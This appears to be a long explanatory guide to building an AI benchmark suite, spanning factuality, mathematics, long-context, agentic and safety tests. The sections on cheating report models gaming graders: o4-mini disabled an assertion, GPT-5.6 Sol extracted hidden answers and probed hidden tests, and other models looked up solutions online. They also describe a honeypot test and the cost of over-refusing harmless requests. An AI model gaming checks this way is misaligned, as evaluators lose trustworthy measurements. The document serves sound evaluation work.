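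The hallucination rate can mislead on its own, because a model that declines every question has a rate of 0%. Combining it with accuracy only partly solves the problem. In its October index, Artificial Analysis gives AA-Omniscience 15 points out of 100, with 10 for accuracy and 5 for non-hallucination. If non-hallucination is 100% minus the hallucination rate, Model A would earn 6.0 of the 15 points and Model B 9.4, but a model that never answered would still earn 5. Publishing the counts of correct, wrong and declined answers is therefore better, because readers can work out any of these scores from them.

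A suite should measure knowledge with a factuality test of this kind, run without search, to show how often the model answers correctly and whether it declines to answer when it can't. The evaluator should replace the questions when the leading models have nearly the same rates of both correct and wrong answers, or when the questions become public. In its latest revision, Artificial Analysis removed saturated questions and those from the public set.

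### Mathematics: answers and proofs

Mathematics benchmarks differ mainly in what the model has to submit. In AIME, an American competition for school students, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Each year's two 15-problem papers make a 30-item benchmark. HMMT, a tournament run by students at Harvard and MIT, also asks for final answers, but these can be fractions or formulas, so the scoring code has to recognize that 1/√2 and √2/2 are equal.

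A high score on these contests shows that a model can reach the right answer to a hard school-level problem, but not that it can explain why the answer is right. Suppose a problem asks for the sum of the first 50 odd numbers. A model can add them up, or notice that the first few totals, 1, 4, 9 and 16, are squares and guess 50², or 2,500. To prove the general rule, it would have to show that the first n odd numbers always add up to n².

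The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) requires proofs. It has six problems, each worth seven points, and graders can give partial credit for an incomplete argument. A high score supports a stronger claim than correct final answers alone would, because it shows that the model can write arguments experts accept. But someone has to read every proof, and one problem can change the score by up to a sixth of the total.

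By the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, the best models had nearly mastered the easier contest problems. Epoch AI rated problems from AIME, USAMO and the International Mathematical Olympiad on a single difficulty scale. Public models solved more than 95% of those rated up to 5, and GPT-5 solved more than 67% of those rated 6 to 7. Artificial Analysis now lists AIME 2025 as a legacy test. AIME 2025 has only 30 items, each worth 3.3 points, so its confidence interval is too wide to rank models that all score near the top. The contests remain useful because people write new problems for them every year. Testing a new model on each year's contest takes little effort and checks that the model hasn't become worse at mathematics.

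Grading proofs is harder to organize, but it can work. Epoch AI notes that the official judges at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad graded AI solutions by the same criteria as human ones. The First Proof project used unpublished results from mathematicians' own research, so each problem had a known solution that no model could have seen. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes the project's second round, in which 30 referees reviewed 39 submissions from four AI systems without knowing who had written them. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. The referees also judged originality, clarity and citations, which a program can't easily do. But the project has few problems, and the organizers would have to repeat the refereeing to test another system.

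### FrontierMath and the saturation of Tier 4

FrontierMath combines research-level difficulty with automatic grading. Each problem has a definite answer, often a whole number or a formula, and the model submits a short Python function that returns it. Epoch AI lets the model run code while it works and limits it to a million tokens.

The problems come in four tiers. Tier 1 problems are about as hard as those in an olympiad or a difficult undergraduate course, and Tier 3 problems resemble a doctoral student's early research. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of Tier 4, often by spending weeks on a small research project and turning the result into one question. The best models solved fewer than 2% of the problems in the first three tiers when those appeared in November 2024, and the best score on Tier 4 was about 5% when it followed in July 2025.

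Epoch AI declared FrontierMath Tier 4 saturated in September 2026, after GPT-6 Astra solved the last problem that no model had solved, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). At least one model had then solved each problem in at least one attempt, but Astra's own score was 97.6%.

That score matches 40 correct answers out of 41, the number of Tier 4 problems left after Epoch AI made two of the 43 public. Each problem is therefore worth 2.4 points. QbitAI gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 90.2% and OpenAI gives it 87.8%, a difference of only one problem.

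Tier 4 can still separate Astra from some older models. Astra's lead of 24.4 points over Claude Opus 5 is more than three times the standard error of the difference. Its lead of 9.8 points over Claude Fable 5.1 is less than twice the standard error, so it could be due to chance. No model can beat Astra by more than one problem, so Tier 4 can't usefully measure progress beyond Astra.

OpenAI had access to some of the FrontierMath problems, which could have given its models an advantage. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the Tier 4 problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but an unfair advantage would have produced the opposite pattern. GPT-5.4 Pro is an older model and was tested on the uncorrected problems, so this doesn't settle whether access helped Astra.

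The other concerns whether a right answer means the model understood the problem. In some earlier solutions, models relied on assumptions that happened to be true but that they hadn't justified. QbitAI quotes Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote the last unsolved problem, as saying that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was close to his own. That is encouraging, but it covers only one problem, and both kinds of solution get the same score if the answer is right.

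The speed of the change also shows that a model's limits are a poor guide to those of its successors. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* combined many runs of the models then available. Together, the models had solved 57% of the problems at least once, and Epoch AI guessed that they would stay below 70% no matter how many times they were run. The estimate may well have been right about those models, but better ones arrived within a year.

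### Problems that nobody had solved

FrontierMath Erdős is the clearest next step for an evaluator whose models have saturated Tier 4. It consists of 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or helped popularize, all unsolved as of August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloging Erdős's problems, chose them from 652 open ones for their difficulty and interest. He included only problems whose solution by a human would deserve a paper in a high-level journal.

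Problem 1, for example, concerns sets of n whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The model has to prove or disprove this in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. A separate program then checks that the model has proved the exact statement, or its negation, without adding assumptions. This requires no answer key or expert grader, but people still have to check that the Lean statement matches the original problem.

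Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra also disproved the conjecture in problem 1, but the researchers left that solution out of the score because it cost $405. They had metered Astra's spending at the lower prices of an older model because Astra's own prices were not yet public.

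A result of two to zero on 68 problems is too small a difference to rank models by itself. Across repeated attempts, some with larger budgets and different settings, Astra solved problem 74 six times out of six and problem 126 four times out of four, so its two successes were probably not luck. It solved five problems at least once across those attempts. The total bill was more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the standard run.

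A solved problem is strong evidence of mathematical ability, but a failure is harder to interpret, because the model may have found a valid argument and reached its spending limit while translating it into Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives an extreme example of how long such a translation can be. An OpenAI model's solution to a different Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because the Lean version had to build up a deep result that the Lean library lacked. The selection of problems is also narrow. It reflects the interests of Erdős and Bloom, and seven of the problems concern one type of number set.

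Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the benchmark's 68 problems by 29 October, many of them in an OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. Because future models may train on those solutions, Epoch AI's remedy is to remove any problem solved before a model's training cutoff and compare all models on the rest. For a model trained after October, that would leave 51 problems. Astra's score on them from the original run would be zero, because both problems it solved are among the 17. The remedy is fair, but it makes the test harder because the easiest problems are removed first.

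Other benchmarks of unsolved problems have their own weaknesses. In FrontierMath: Open Problems, the model must produce an object that a program can check, such as a particular graph, so it doesn't have to write a Lean proof. Adamczewski and Bloom report that the benchmark's creators think 10–40% of its 50 problems may have no solution of the required kind. OEIS Open has 492 conjectures about number sequences and uses Lean, which allows a finer scale, but many of the conjectures may be of little interest to mathematicians.

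The mathematics benchmark for a frontier model should test research ability on problems without known answers, and FrontierMath Erdős is the best choice for this. The evaluator should report the number of problems solved and the cost of each, since a score of 3% gives little information. A developer whose model is well below Astra's level will learn more from Tier 4. FrontierMath Erdős will need replacing when the leading models solve most of it, or when too few problems remain for a comparison after those with published solutions are removed.

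### Long context

A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take in at once. Long-context benchmarks test how well a model uses a large input, with tasks that range from finding one sentence to reasoning across a set of documents.

In the simplest long-context test, the evaluator hides an unrelated sentence, such as "the code for the blue door is 4417", in hundreds of pages of text, asks for the code, and marks the answer right or wrong. A high score shows that the model can find a distinctive detail in a long input. But the model hardly needs to understand the rest of the text, because the sentence stands out and the question repeats its key words. Frontier models have done well on this test for some time.

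MRCR makes the search harder by adding near-copies. The input is a long conversation in which the user makes similar requests several times. In the eight-needle version, for example, the user might ask for eight different poems about penguins, and at the end the model has to reproduce the sixth. Matching key words can't distinguish the poems, so the model has to keep track of their order. The scoring code rates the reply's similarity to the original text from 0 to 1. A high score shows that the model can find and copy the right passage, but not that it can draw conclusions from it.

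In GraphWalks, the model gets a long list of links between coded points, such as "A leads to B" and "B leads to D", and has to say which points it reaches by following the links for a given number of steps. Any link can matter, so the model has to combine information rather than find one passage. Missing points and wrong points both lower the score. If four points are correct and the model lists three of them plus a wrong one, three-quarters of its list is right and it has found three-quarters of the answer, so it scores 75%. The model should work without tools, because with a code interpreter it could write a short program to follow the links, and the test would measure coding.

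Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos scored 80% on GraphWalks, where earlier models had scored less than 40%. It suggests that this type of test may soon stop being useful.

Reasoning over real documents is closest to what customers do. An item might supply several companies' annual reports and ask which firm's profit margin fell most after adjusting for a one-time sale. The model has to find the figures, notice the sale in a footnote and do the calculation. A high score is evidence that the model can do useful work, but a low one is hard to explain, because the failure could come from reading, reasoning or arithmetic. If the model succeeds when the evaluator gives it only the relevant pages, the length of the input was probably the problem.

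AA-LCR tests this kind of reasoning on sets of documents that average around 100,000 tokens, which is too short to test a million-token context window. Artificial Analysis dropped AA-LCR from its index in October. It kept GDP.pdf, which tests reasoning over professional documents and on which models still have plenty of room to improve. In September, Artificial Analysis found that Astra met every grading criterion on 31% of GDP.pdf attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol on 27%.

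### Why length belongs in the score

OpenAI's MRCR results show why one average over all lengths isn't enough. The launch page for Astra does report the 100% score that others have repeated, and the full results for the eight-needle version are:

| Input length in tokens | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| 256K–512K | 100.0% | 91.5% |
| 512K–1M | 96.3% | 73.8% |

OpenAI measured these scores itself, at whichever effort setting gave the best result, and the page has no MRCR results for other developers' models. The scores support the claim that Astra can find and copy the right passage from up to 512,000 tokens, or roughly 380,000 English words, but not that it can reason over a text of that length. Astra's lead over Sol was 22.5 points in the longest MRCR band but only 4 points on GDP.pdf. The tests differ in many ways, so the gaps aren't directly comparable, but there is little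 reason to expect a gain in copying to carry over fully to document work.

An average across length bands can also hide a weakness on long inputs. Sol's average would be 82.7% if both bands had the same number of items and 88.0% if four-fifths of the items were in the shorter band, with no change in the model. A customer with a 700,000-token archive couldn't tell from either figure that Sol scores about 74% at that length. An evaluator should report a score and the number of items for each length band. Placing the same questions in inputs of different lengths helps separate the effect of length from that of question difficulty. Models also divide text into tokens differently, so a fair comparison uses the same documents for every model, even if the token counts differ.

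An advertised context window is only the amount of input the software will accept. Sol accepts inputs in the longest band but still loses about a quarter of the available score there. Products can also handle long jobs without relying on the window. In Codex, OpenAI's coding product, Astra can keep notes and search earlier parts of a session after the window fills. A good result with those features shows that the whole system works, but the evaluator would need a separate run without them to test how well the model uses its window.

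The suite's long-context benchmark should test whether the model can use the full input length its developer advertises. MRCR can do this cheaply if the evaluator reports results for each length band up to that limit. Once the leading models score too close to the maximum in the longest band to distinguish between them, evaluators should replace it with a test on real documents of the same length. Astra already scores 96.3%, so that point is probably near.

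## Coding and agentic benchmarks

In an agentic benchmark, the model uses tools over many steps to change something, such as a program, a spreadsheet or a customer's booking. Coding benchmarks now mostly work this way. The evaluator has to judge the result, whereas for a question about a document, they can compare the model's answer with a key.

### One task from start to score

A bug fix from SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark in which OpenAI found many flawed tests, shows the steps. A Python project contained an assertion, a line that stops the program if a given condition is false. A bug report said that the assertion failed when certain keys and values overlapped, and suggested removing the duplicates. CAISI published part of the log of OpenAI's o4-mini working on this task.

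The harness first starts a container, an isolated environment with the software needed to run the project and the project's code as it was before the fix. Every trial starts from an identical container, so nothing left over from one trial can affect the next. The scaffold then sends the model the bug report and the rules, and gives it tools, here a command line and a file editor. The model requests a command, the scaffold runs it in the container and returns the output, and the model chooses its next command.

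This continues until the model submits its work or reaches a limit on time, tokens, steps or cost. If the limit is too tight, the score partly measures how quickly the model works, so the evaluator should check whether a larger budget changes it. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026), which introduced the computer-use benchmark of the same name, reports that GPT-5.5 scored about 14% whether it had 150, 300 or 500 steps. Running out of steps was therefore probably not its main problem.

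When the model stops, the harness restores the original test files, in case the model edited them, and runs the hidden tests on the final code. The trial scores 1 if the required tests pass and 0 if they don't, regardless of what the model says it did.

o4-mini passed this task without fixing the bug. It disabled the assertion, so the program no longer stopped, but the duplicates were still there. A passing score shows that the final code satisfied the tests, and the evaluator has to read the log to find out how.

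### How the test changes with the work

Terminal-Bench extends the same method from bug fixes to almost anything a person can do at a command line, such as configuring a server or training a small model. Each task has an instruction, a container, a set of tests and a reference solution that proves the task is possible (*On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, 2026). Version 2.0 has 89 tasks in 16 categories (*Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement*, 2026). The benchmark comes with its own basic scaffold, which sends keystrokes to a terminal.

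A high score shows that a model can finish a technical job and produce a working result. It may be weaker evidence of how well the model handles ordinary work. *TerminalWorld* (2026) argues that tasks in benchmarks of this kind often differ from what developers do every day.

The version number matters when comparing benchmark scores. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Sonnet 5 closes the gap to the pricier Opus* reports 80.4% for Sonnet 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, while OpenAI reports 57.9% for GPT-6 Astra on version 4.0. The higher score doesn't show that Sonnet 5 is better, because the two versions are different tests.

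Terminal-Bench 4.0 is a good coding benchmark for the suite because it still distinguishes between models that other coding tests can't. Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash score almost the same on DeepSWE, but on Terminal-Bench 4.0 Gemini scores only 19.1%, while Astra scores close to Claude Fable 5.1's 55.8%. The difference between Astra and Claude is too small to show which is better. Evaluators should replace the benchmark when the leading models' scores cluster near the top.

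BrowseComp tests web research. Each of its 1,266 questions has a short answer that is hard to find but easy to check, such as the title of an obscure article that fits several clues. Grading covers only the final answer, so a high score shows that the model can track down a fact, but not that it can weigh conflicting sources or write a reliable report. On Astra's launch page, Astra, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol score between 90.4% and 91.5%. These scores are too close to rank the three models, because two single runs at this level need to differ by about 2.2 points before the gap is distinguishable from chance. BrowseComp can still catch regressions.

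Web research is also hard to test fairly because the web changes and some pages contain the benchmark's answers. CAISI cites an experiment in which the evaluation company Scale AI found models looking up answers to the benchmarks they were being tested on. Blocking Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, reduced the models' performance by about 15%.

In tau-bench, the model works as a customer-service agent for an airline or a shop, and another language model plays the customer. The agent has a written company policy and tools for reading and changing a database of orders or bookings. A customer might ask for a ticket change that the policy forbids, and the agent should refuse. The grader compares the final database with the correct one and, on some tasks, checks the reply for required information. A high score is evidence that the model can follow rules when a customer asks it to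 do something else. The newer τ²-bench has the same basic design, and frontier models already score close to 100% on its telecom part.

GDPval tests professional work that has no single right answer. OpenAI built it from tasks in 44 occupations, such as preparing a legal brief or an engineering plan. Experts in each occupation compare the model's work with a human professional's, without knowing which is which, and choose the better one or call a tie. If the model wins 30 of 100 comparisons and ties 20, its win rate is 30%, but its rate of wins or ties is 50%. Neither rate measures how much of the work was correct, because the experts may prefer the less flawed of two bad documents. A judge model can make the comparisons more cheaply, but the evaluator has to validate it against the experts first.

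Agents' Last Exam tests similar work to GDPval but scores it differently. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes Agents' Last Exam as having more than 1,000 tasks from experts in 55 professional fields, with graders that compare the model's files with hidden reference files. Its scores help show whether a model meets a fixed standard, while GDPval's help show whether it is as good as a particular professional. A buyer deciding whether to give a job to a model may want both.

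### Computer use and partial credit

The original OSWorld gives a model a desktop computer in a known starting state and an instruction. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) explains that the model works from screenshots and acts by moving the mouse, clicking and typing, and that a script then inspects the machine's final state. Most of the tasks are short, with the median task taking a person about two minutes. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on a corrected version of the benchmark.

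OSWorld 2.0 has 108 much longer tasks, which take people a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the model files a travel expense claim. It has to read the company's guidelines, find receipts in an email account, match them to bank charges and recover an employee's details from an old report. A new email can change the task partway through, and a simulated user can answer questions if the model asks.

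Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average, which the grader applies to the final state. Programs do most of the checking, and judge models account for 11.5% of the total score. If task i earns a score sᵢ between 0 and 1, and there are N tasks, then

partial credit = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

full completion = (number of tasks with sᵢ = 1) / N

The two rules can give very different pictures of the same runs. *OSWorld 2.0* reports these results for three models with a budget of 500 steps, each allowed to take several actions per step:

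| Model | Full completion | Partial credit | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | $33.60 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $25.50 |

Opus 4.8 earned an average of about 43% of the credit on the tasks it didn't finish. Developers can see from this that the model made substantial progress, but an employee can't submit a partly finished expense claim. Even a task that passes 26 of its 27 checkpoints can be worthless if the one it fails is the amount of money.

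GPT-5.5 scores higher than Opus 4.7 on partial credit but lower on full completion. With only 108 tasks, neither gap is large enough to be sure of. A safer conclusion is that the two models make about the same progress and that Opus 4.7 may complete more tasks.

OpenAI's 72.6% for Astra is a partial-credit score, so comparing it with Opus 4.8's 20.6% for full completion would greatly exaggerate the difference between the models. Astra's full-completion score could be anything from zero to about 72%, because the same average can come from many half-finished tasks or from a mix of completed and failed ones.

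Even the two partial-credit scores, 72.6% and 54.8%, are not directly comparable. The Opus 4.8 result covers all 108 tasks in the benchmark's June release. OpenAI used the August release and ran only the tasks that work without internet access. *RSIAgent* (2026), which used the same set, reports that there are 82 of these. The 26 missing tasks may be harder or easier than the rest.

The best comparison for Astra is Claude Opus 5, which scored 70.2% on the August offline set, also with partial credit. The 2.4-point gap equals about two tasks. OpenAI notes that the Claude score comes from the official settings, and that Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 used modified tasks and grading. At least three kinds of "OSWorld 2.0 score" have therefore been reported.

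The suite should use OSWorld 2.0 for computer use and report both full completion and partial credit, along with the release, task set and step budget. Full completion should come first when the reader wants to know whether to delegate a whole job. Partial credit is more useful for tracking progress while models finish few tasks. One pass through all 108 tasks with Opus 4.8 would cost about $7,800, so repeated trials are expensive.

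### At least one success, or every time

Anthropic's pass@30 on Cybench is one case of pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k trials. A stricter measure, pass^k, is the share it solves in all k. If the model has a probability p of solving a task and the trials are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

If a model has an 80% chance of completing a task on each independent trial, the chance that at least one of four trials succeeds (pass@4) is 1 − 0.2⁴, or 99.8%, and the chance that all four succeed (pass^4) is 0.8⁴, or 41%. Pass@k suits a programmer who can run the model several times and recognize a good result, while pass^k suits a refund system that handles every request once with nobody checking it.

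These figures assume that every task is equally hard for the model. If it always solves 80% of the tasks and never solves the others, then pass@4 and pass^4 are both 80%. Real models fall between these two cases. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what software does without seeing its source code, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If every task had been equally hard and the attempts independent, Sol would have solved 96.2% within four attempts, so it must have kept failing many of the same tasks. Astra went from 88.0% to 99.2%, so with more attempts it solved nearly all the tasks it had first missed.

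An evaluator should estimate pass@k and pass^k by running each task more than k times, rather than calculate them from the average score. Suppose a model solves a task in 8 of 10 trials. Of the 210 possible groups of four trials, 70 contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^4 is 70/210, or 33%. Every group contains at least one success, so the estimate of pass@4 is 100%. The evaluator does this for each task and averages the results.

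Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured how often models repeat their successes and failures. The Princeton team ran 15 models five times per task on GAIA, a set of 165 general assistant tasks, and on 26 airline tasks from tau-bench. They had started with 50 airline tasks but kept only those that earlier researchers had found free of errors. For each task they calculated

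outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeeded. Five successes or five failures give a consistency of 1, four successes give 0.36 and three give 0.04. A model that always fails is perfectly consistent, so this number is useful only next to the ordinary score.

Consistency was low for every model. Models that could solve a task often failed it on another run, even though the researchers had turned off deliberate randomness wherever the developer allowed it. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

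The team also reworded the instructions without changing their meaning and made some of the tools fail on purpose. Most models handled the tool failures well, but many were sensitive to the rewording. Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved moderately on tau-bench and barely on GAIA, while accuracy rose much faster. Recent models did improve at judging how likely they were to have succeeded, and they broke fewer of the airline's rules, although wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation.

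This is good evidence that an accuracy score can hide unreliable behavior, but it comes from two benchmarks with one scaffold each. The study's newest models include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so it doesn't show how reliable Astra is. Running the suite's customer-service tasks at least five times and reporting pass^k would add information that the nearly saturated average score no longer gives.

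### Checking the tasks and the grader

An agentic benchmark has more parts than a list of questions, and each can fail. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) turned the common failures into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which is built around two conditions. Task validity means that a model can succeed at a task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to test. Outcome validity means that the grader reports a success if and only if the model did the task. Zhu and colleagues assessed ten popular benchmarks and found that seven violated task validity and seven violated outcome validity.

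In one version of tau-bench, 38% of the airline tasks were intentionally impossible, and the grader counted these as solved if the database hadn't changed. A program that did nothing therefore scored 38%, higher than an agent based on GPT-4o. A program that printed the entire database scored 40%, because the grader searched some replies for a required piece of text and ignored everything else.

Two other coding benchmarks had flaws that could inflate scores. SWE-Lancer kept its tests where the model could overwrite them, so a model could score 100% without solving anything. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics chips, varied the numbers it fed to the code but not their arrangement, so it overestimated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.

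Errors can also lower scores. In the original OSWorld, 13 of the 46 tasks that used the Chrome browser had broken because websites had changed since the benchmark's release. This lowered one agent's score on the Chrome tasks by 28 points. OSWorld 2.0 avoids this problem by running its own copies of 31 websites.

An evaluator can catch many of these faults before testing any model:

- Run an agent that does nothing, and one that returns everything it can find. Both should score close to zero.
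- Run the reference solution for every task. Each one should pass.
- Check that the model can't read or change the tests or the answers, and that every trial starts from a clean environment.
- Freeze software versions and websites, and stop the run if an outside service fails.
- Look for odd patterns in a pilot run. If strong models always fail an easy task, it may be impossible, and if they succeed only on hard ones, there may be a shortcut.

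Evaluators should test the grader on correct solutions that look unusual and wrong ones that look right. The grader should also check for damage outside the task. In one run of OSWorld 2.0, a model uploaded a project as instructed but published a secret access key along with it. A grader that checked only for the upload would have missed the exposed key.

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, and reduced its overestimation of performance by 33 percentage points. Most of this came from a grader that looked for a certain command in a database log without checking that the command had run. The last part of the checklist covers reporting, and benchmark creators have begun to publish their answers to it. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), for example, goes through the list and acknowledges that its own main gap is that it has no score for human researchers.

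### Cheating and transcript review

A benchmark can pass all these checks and still have loopholes that only a capable model will find. CAISI searched the logs of its past evaluations for such loopholes and divided what it found into two kinds. In solution contamination, the model obtains information about the answer that it shouldn't have, such as by finding a published solution online. In grader gaming, the model satisfies the automatic grader without doing the task, as o4-mini did when it disabled the assertion.

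CAISI counts any solution that violates the evaluator's intent as cheating, whether or not the model broke a stated rule or understood what the evaluator wanted. This definition makes sense for measurement, since an unintended solution distorts the score either way, but it would be a poor basis for judging whether a model is dishonest.

Successful cheating was fairly rare on most of CAISI's benchmarks. In Cybench, the model has to break into a system and find a secret string. GPT-5 found the string or a walkthrough online three times across the 40 tasks, and o3 did so once. On SWE-bench Verified, with one trial on each of 498 tasks, o3 twice copied from a newer version of the software. o4-mini passed five tasks with code that satisfied the tests but clearly didn't fix the problem, which added one percentage point to its score. Failed attempts were much more common. CAISI checked the Cybench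 logs of 14 models for guessing and found that every model had tried to guess a secret string at least once, but none had succeeded.

These logs come from models that were current in 2025, and CAISI warns that its review may have missed some cases. The problem may grow as models improve. CAISI cites research that tested leading models on impossible versions of common benchmarks, which they could pass only by cheating. Some cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often.

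The evidence is in the transcript. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, from the UK AI Security Institute, describes this as a log of the agent's activity, including the original instructions and the model's comments. Transcripts can be too long and numerous for people to read in full, so CAISI has language models read them first. CAISI recommends the following approach:

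1. Give the reviewing models the task, the result and the intended solution. Without the solution, they often mistake legitimate methods for cheating.
2. List examples of what counts as cheating on this benchmark and what doesn't.
3. Start with reviewers that flag too much, such as every use of the internet, because a person can dismiss a false alarm but will never see a case that the reviewers missed.
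4. Use several reviewing models, and rewrite the instructions where they disagree.
5. Have people check the flagged transcripts, and save their decisions for testing the next version of the reviewer.

When the review finds a loophole, the evaluator can close it or forbid models from using it. CAISI now runs its coding evaluations offline. In its cybersecurity evaluations, it lets models install software and visit approved sites, because human experts also look things up and a complete ban on internet access might make a model seem weaker than it is.

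Clear rules also help. On CVE-Bench, where the model has to attack a server through a particular vulnerability, GPT-4o instead flooded the server with data until it stopped responding. CAISI's instructions hadn't prohibited this. CAISI now tells the model that it must use the vulnerability and that causing the effect another way counts as a failure. The evaluator has to enforce this rule, or models that obey it will score lower than models that don't.

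### One model, three time horizons

How evaluators score cheating can affect a model's result more than its honest performance does. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found this when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release. METR gives models software tasks and records how long each one takes a skilled person. It then estimates the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) notes that the horizon measures human working time, so a model with a ten-hour horizon may finish a ten-hour task much sooner.

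The estimate comes from a curve that relates success to task length. In simplified form,

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is exactly one half. The evaluator chooses the values of h and b that best fit the model's successes and failures.

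METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
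|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* says that METR's tasks take people between a few minutes and a day. The test has no 70-hour or 270-hour tasks, so the two larger estimates extend the curve far beyond the data. Changing a few results on the longest tasks can then move the estimate by days or weeks.

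None of the three ways to score attempts that involve cheating is clearly right. Counting them as failures underestimates a model that could have solved the task honestly but took a shortcut. Counting them as successes credits an ability the test wasn't meant to measure. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other models at software and research tasks, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The shared scores are weaker evidence than an independent test. METR also discloses that OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but says this didn't change its conclusions.

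Evaluators should decide how to treat cheating before they see the results. Counting it as failure is a reasonable default, since it gives models no credit for breaking the rules. But when the score is meant to rule out a dangerous capability, that default can make the model look safer than it is, so evaluators should rerun the affected tasks with the loophole closed. They should publish the number of flagged attempts and the score under each treatment.

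## Safety benchmarks

There are four kinds of safety test, and they differ in what counts as a good result. Unlike on most benchmarks, a low score on a test of hacking skill is reassuring, provided it reflects the model's full ability.

Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could help someone do serious harm. In FrontierCyber, for example, the model has to find and exploit security flaws in real software and hardware. The security company Irregular ran this test on GPT-6 Astra.

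Refusal tests measure whether the model turns down harmful requests. They also need harmless requests on similar subjects, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the harmful ones. BioTIER, which the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio used on Astra, includes both kinds of request.

Misuse-resistance tests measure whether the model still refuses when someone tries to trick it, which is called jailbreaking. OpenAI's static jailbreak test is a fixed set of prompts written by attacker models that the company had instructed to get past its GPT models' refusals.

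Tests of conduct measure what the model does on its own initiative, such as deceiving the user or going beyond what the user authorized. In OpenAI's ExploitGym honeypot test, a model working on a very hard hacking problem has a chance to attack a system outside its assignment.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has results of all four kinds:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Safer result |
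|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, challenges solved | 15.0% | 38.1% | Lower |
| BioTIER, harmful requests refused | 66.2% | 82.9% | Higher |
| BioTIER, harmless requests allowed | 99% | 95.3% | Higher |
| Static jailbreaks resisted, high-risk biology | 5.8% | 97.3% | Higher |
| ExploitGym honeypot, runs with an attack | 55.4% | 0% | Lower |

### Why one safety score misleads

If an evaluator reversed the scores in some rows so that higher always meant safer, then averaged all the rows, Sol would score 60.1 and Astra 87.5. Yet Astra is the first model that OpenAI has placed at its Critical level for cybersecurity, which covers models that can attack many well-protected systems without human help. The average does not show this danger because Astra's better behavior outweighs its greater ability to do damage. Behavior and capability call for different responses, and a more capable model needs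 stronger safeguards and tighter access however well it behaves in tests.

A single behavior can also change several scores at once. A model that refuses more often will resist more jailbreaks and may look less capable of harm, but it will also refuse more legitimate requests. OpenAI suspects that frequent refusal explains some of the high jailbreak scores of GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model in the same family.

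The number of harmless requests a model refuses for each harmful one it stops depends on how common harmful requests are. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 biology requests are harmful. At the refusal rates measured on BioTIER, Astra would refuse 17 more of the harmful requests than Sol, but also about 366 more of the harmless ones. Whether that is worthwhile could depend on whether the 17 requests concern weapons or minor hazards. BioTIER's requests may be harder to judge than ordinary ones, so these numbers are only illustrative. Evaluators should always publish the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests together.

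### When a low score is the costly mistake

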